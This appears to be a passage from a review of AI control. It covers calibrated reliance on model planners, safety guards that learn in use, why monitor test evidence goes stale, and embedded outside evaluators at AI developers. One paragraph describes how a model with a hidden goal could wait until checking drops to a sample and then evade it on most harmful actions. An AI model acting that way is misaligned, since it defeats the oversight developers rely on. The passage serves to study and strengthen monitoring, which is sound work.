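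A system with a verified check like that program never carries out an invalid plan, however unreliable the model is. Samani and Atkeson say a system without such a check can still limit its risk by calibration. They describe KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model scores the possible next actions. The designers use examples with known answers to set a score threshold, so that the actions above it include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If only one action scores above the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user. The probability is an average over many instructions, and it holds only if new instructions come from the same mix as the examples.

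Basing reliance on a model's record can also stop a system from collecting the evidence it needs. If it stops checking plans because they have been good, it will not detect when they get worse. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend that designers keep checking a random sample and re-estimate reliability whenever the model, the machine or the type of input changes. The few comparisons they found suggest that adapting reliance can improve performance.

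Their review concerns models that make mistakes, and a model with a hidden goal would be harder to handle. If a developer rewarded good behaviour by checking one action in ten instead of every action, a model that had been waiting for this would have a 90% chance of avoiding a check on any one harmful action. The developer could keep checking every irreversible action. For other actions, such a model's good record under close checking is weak evidence of how it would behave under looser checking.

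### Monitors that learn in use

Since a fixed monitor falls behind as the monitored model improves, a developer will want to keep updating it. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at two speeds. After each task, the system revises a set of written safety rules, permissions and notes on past cases. Less often, it retrains the guard, a small model that judges whether each step is safe. The retraining penalizes misses more than false alarms.

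The system ran on a sequence of 1,024 tasks, many of which contained attacks, and the guard was retrained once, halfway through. The system then ran on 300 new tasks with everything frozen.

| Version | Unsafe outcomes during the sequence | Unsafe outcomes on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| A fixed guard | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| Rules updated, guard fixed | 18.0% | 7.7% |
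| Rules updated, guard retrained | 14.0% | 7.7% |

Updating the rules clearly helped, and the agent also completed more of its tasks. The evidence for retraining the guard is weaker because the first retraining did not change unsafe outcomes on the new tasks. A second retraining, after the whole sequence, lowered them to 5.7%. On a separate benchmark, the retrained guard caught 75.5% of unsafe cases, up from 72.8%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 10.4% to 11.7%.

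The experiment is easier than AI control in two ways. The benchmarks reported after every task whether the outcome had been safe, information that Overman and Bayati's method also needs. The model doing the tasks was also frozen, so the experiment does not test whether a learning guard can keep up with a model that is also changing.

In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) update a guard by having language models write new checking programs whenever they identify a new kind of risk. The system stores the programs and combines them with later ones. It outperformed four existing defences in every combination of three benchmarks and four underlying models. But with two of the models, more than 20% of the new programs on average contained security vulnerabilities.

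The system therefore audits each program before reusing it. In one group of programming tasks, this reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 45% to 8%. A language model counted the vulnerabilities, so these figures have the usual problem of one learned component checking another. They still show that an update can introduce new faults.

Each update also weakens the evidence a developer has collected. A perfect score on 300 independent attacks limits the miss rate to about 1%, but only for the version tested. The next version may give different verdicts, so it needs its own tests. A developer that updated the monitor every week would need 15,600 new attacks a year just to maintain that 1% limit. Reusing the old attacks takes less work, but if the developer improved the monitor using its failures on them, a better score mainly shows that the monitor has learned those attacks. Something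 similar happened to Zabolotnii's gates, which scored perfectly on the cases that had prompted the changes and then admitted about a quarter of the harmful cases written by someone else.

ActivFORMS avoids this problem because engineers can run the model checker again on each new loop. A learned monitor has no equivalent, but a developer can preserve some of the old evidence by keeping the old version running and flagging an action if either version does. The combined monitor catches everything the old one caught, but it also raises more false alarms, which can add up with each version the developer keeps.

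Even this does not keep the evidence valid when the monitored model changes. The old miss rate was measured on one model's harmful actions, or on the testers' imitation of them, and a new model may act differently. An approval in Zabolotnii's contract lapses when anything the reviewer relied on changes. A developer could apply the same rule to monitor tests, but would then have to delay each new model until the tests were finished.

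### Outside evaluators with inside access

All of these repairs depend on someone testing the system and reporting the results honestly. The tester is usually the developer, which also trained both the monitored model and the monitor, and loses money when it delays a release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began giving outside evaluators internal access.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model from outside is not enough. Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its release. Many risks also depend as much on procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't examine internal use or procedures at all. Models may also recognise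 that they are being tested.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The company wants evaluators to hold no equity in it and to be financially and operationally independent of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

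OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Two of the assessors have described their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. One of their questions is whether reasoning related to subversion would be detectable, which affects how far OpenAI can rely on its monitors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

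Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Some evidence already suggests that inside access helps. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, the company was less certain and considered a factor above two plausible. METR read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Nobody outside the company could have made that correction from the public report. METR and Redwood Research likewise needed deep access to find the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

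Redaction limits how much of this the public can check. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's November assessment of the company's progress had to take much of the conclusion on trust. Apollo Research's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable even if OpenAI redacts some of the findings, because readers can tell whether Apollo found nothing or was unable to look.

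Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's specific safety claims. A developer could claim, for example, that its monitor catches at least 95% of a defined set of harmful actions with a stated false alarm rate. The document also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

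Using outside evaluators separates the people who judge the evidence from those who profit from it. This makes it harder for a developer to choose flattering tests or leave out bad results, but it doesn't make the tests more powerful. The evaluators can also share blind spots. Since METR works inside both companies, an error in its methods could affect what the public learns about each.
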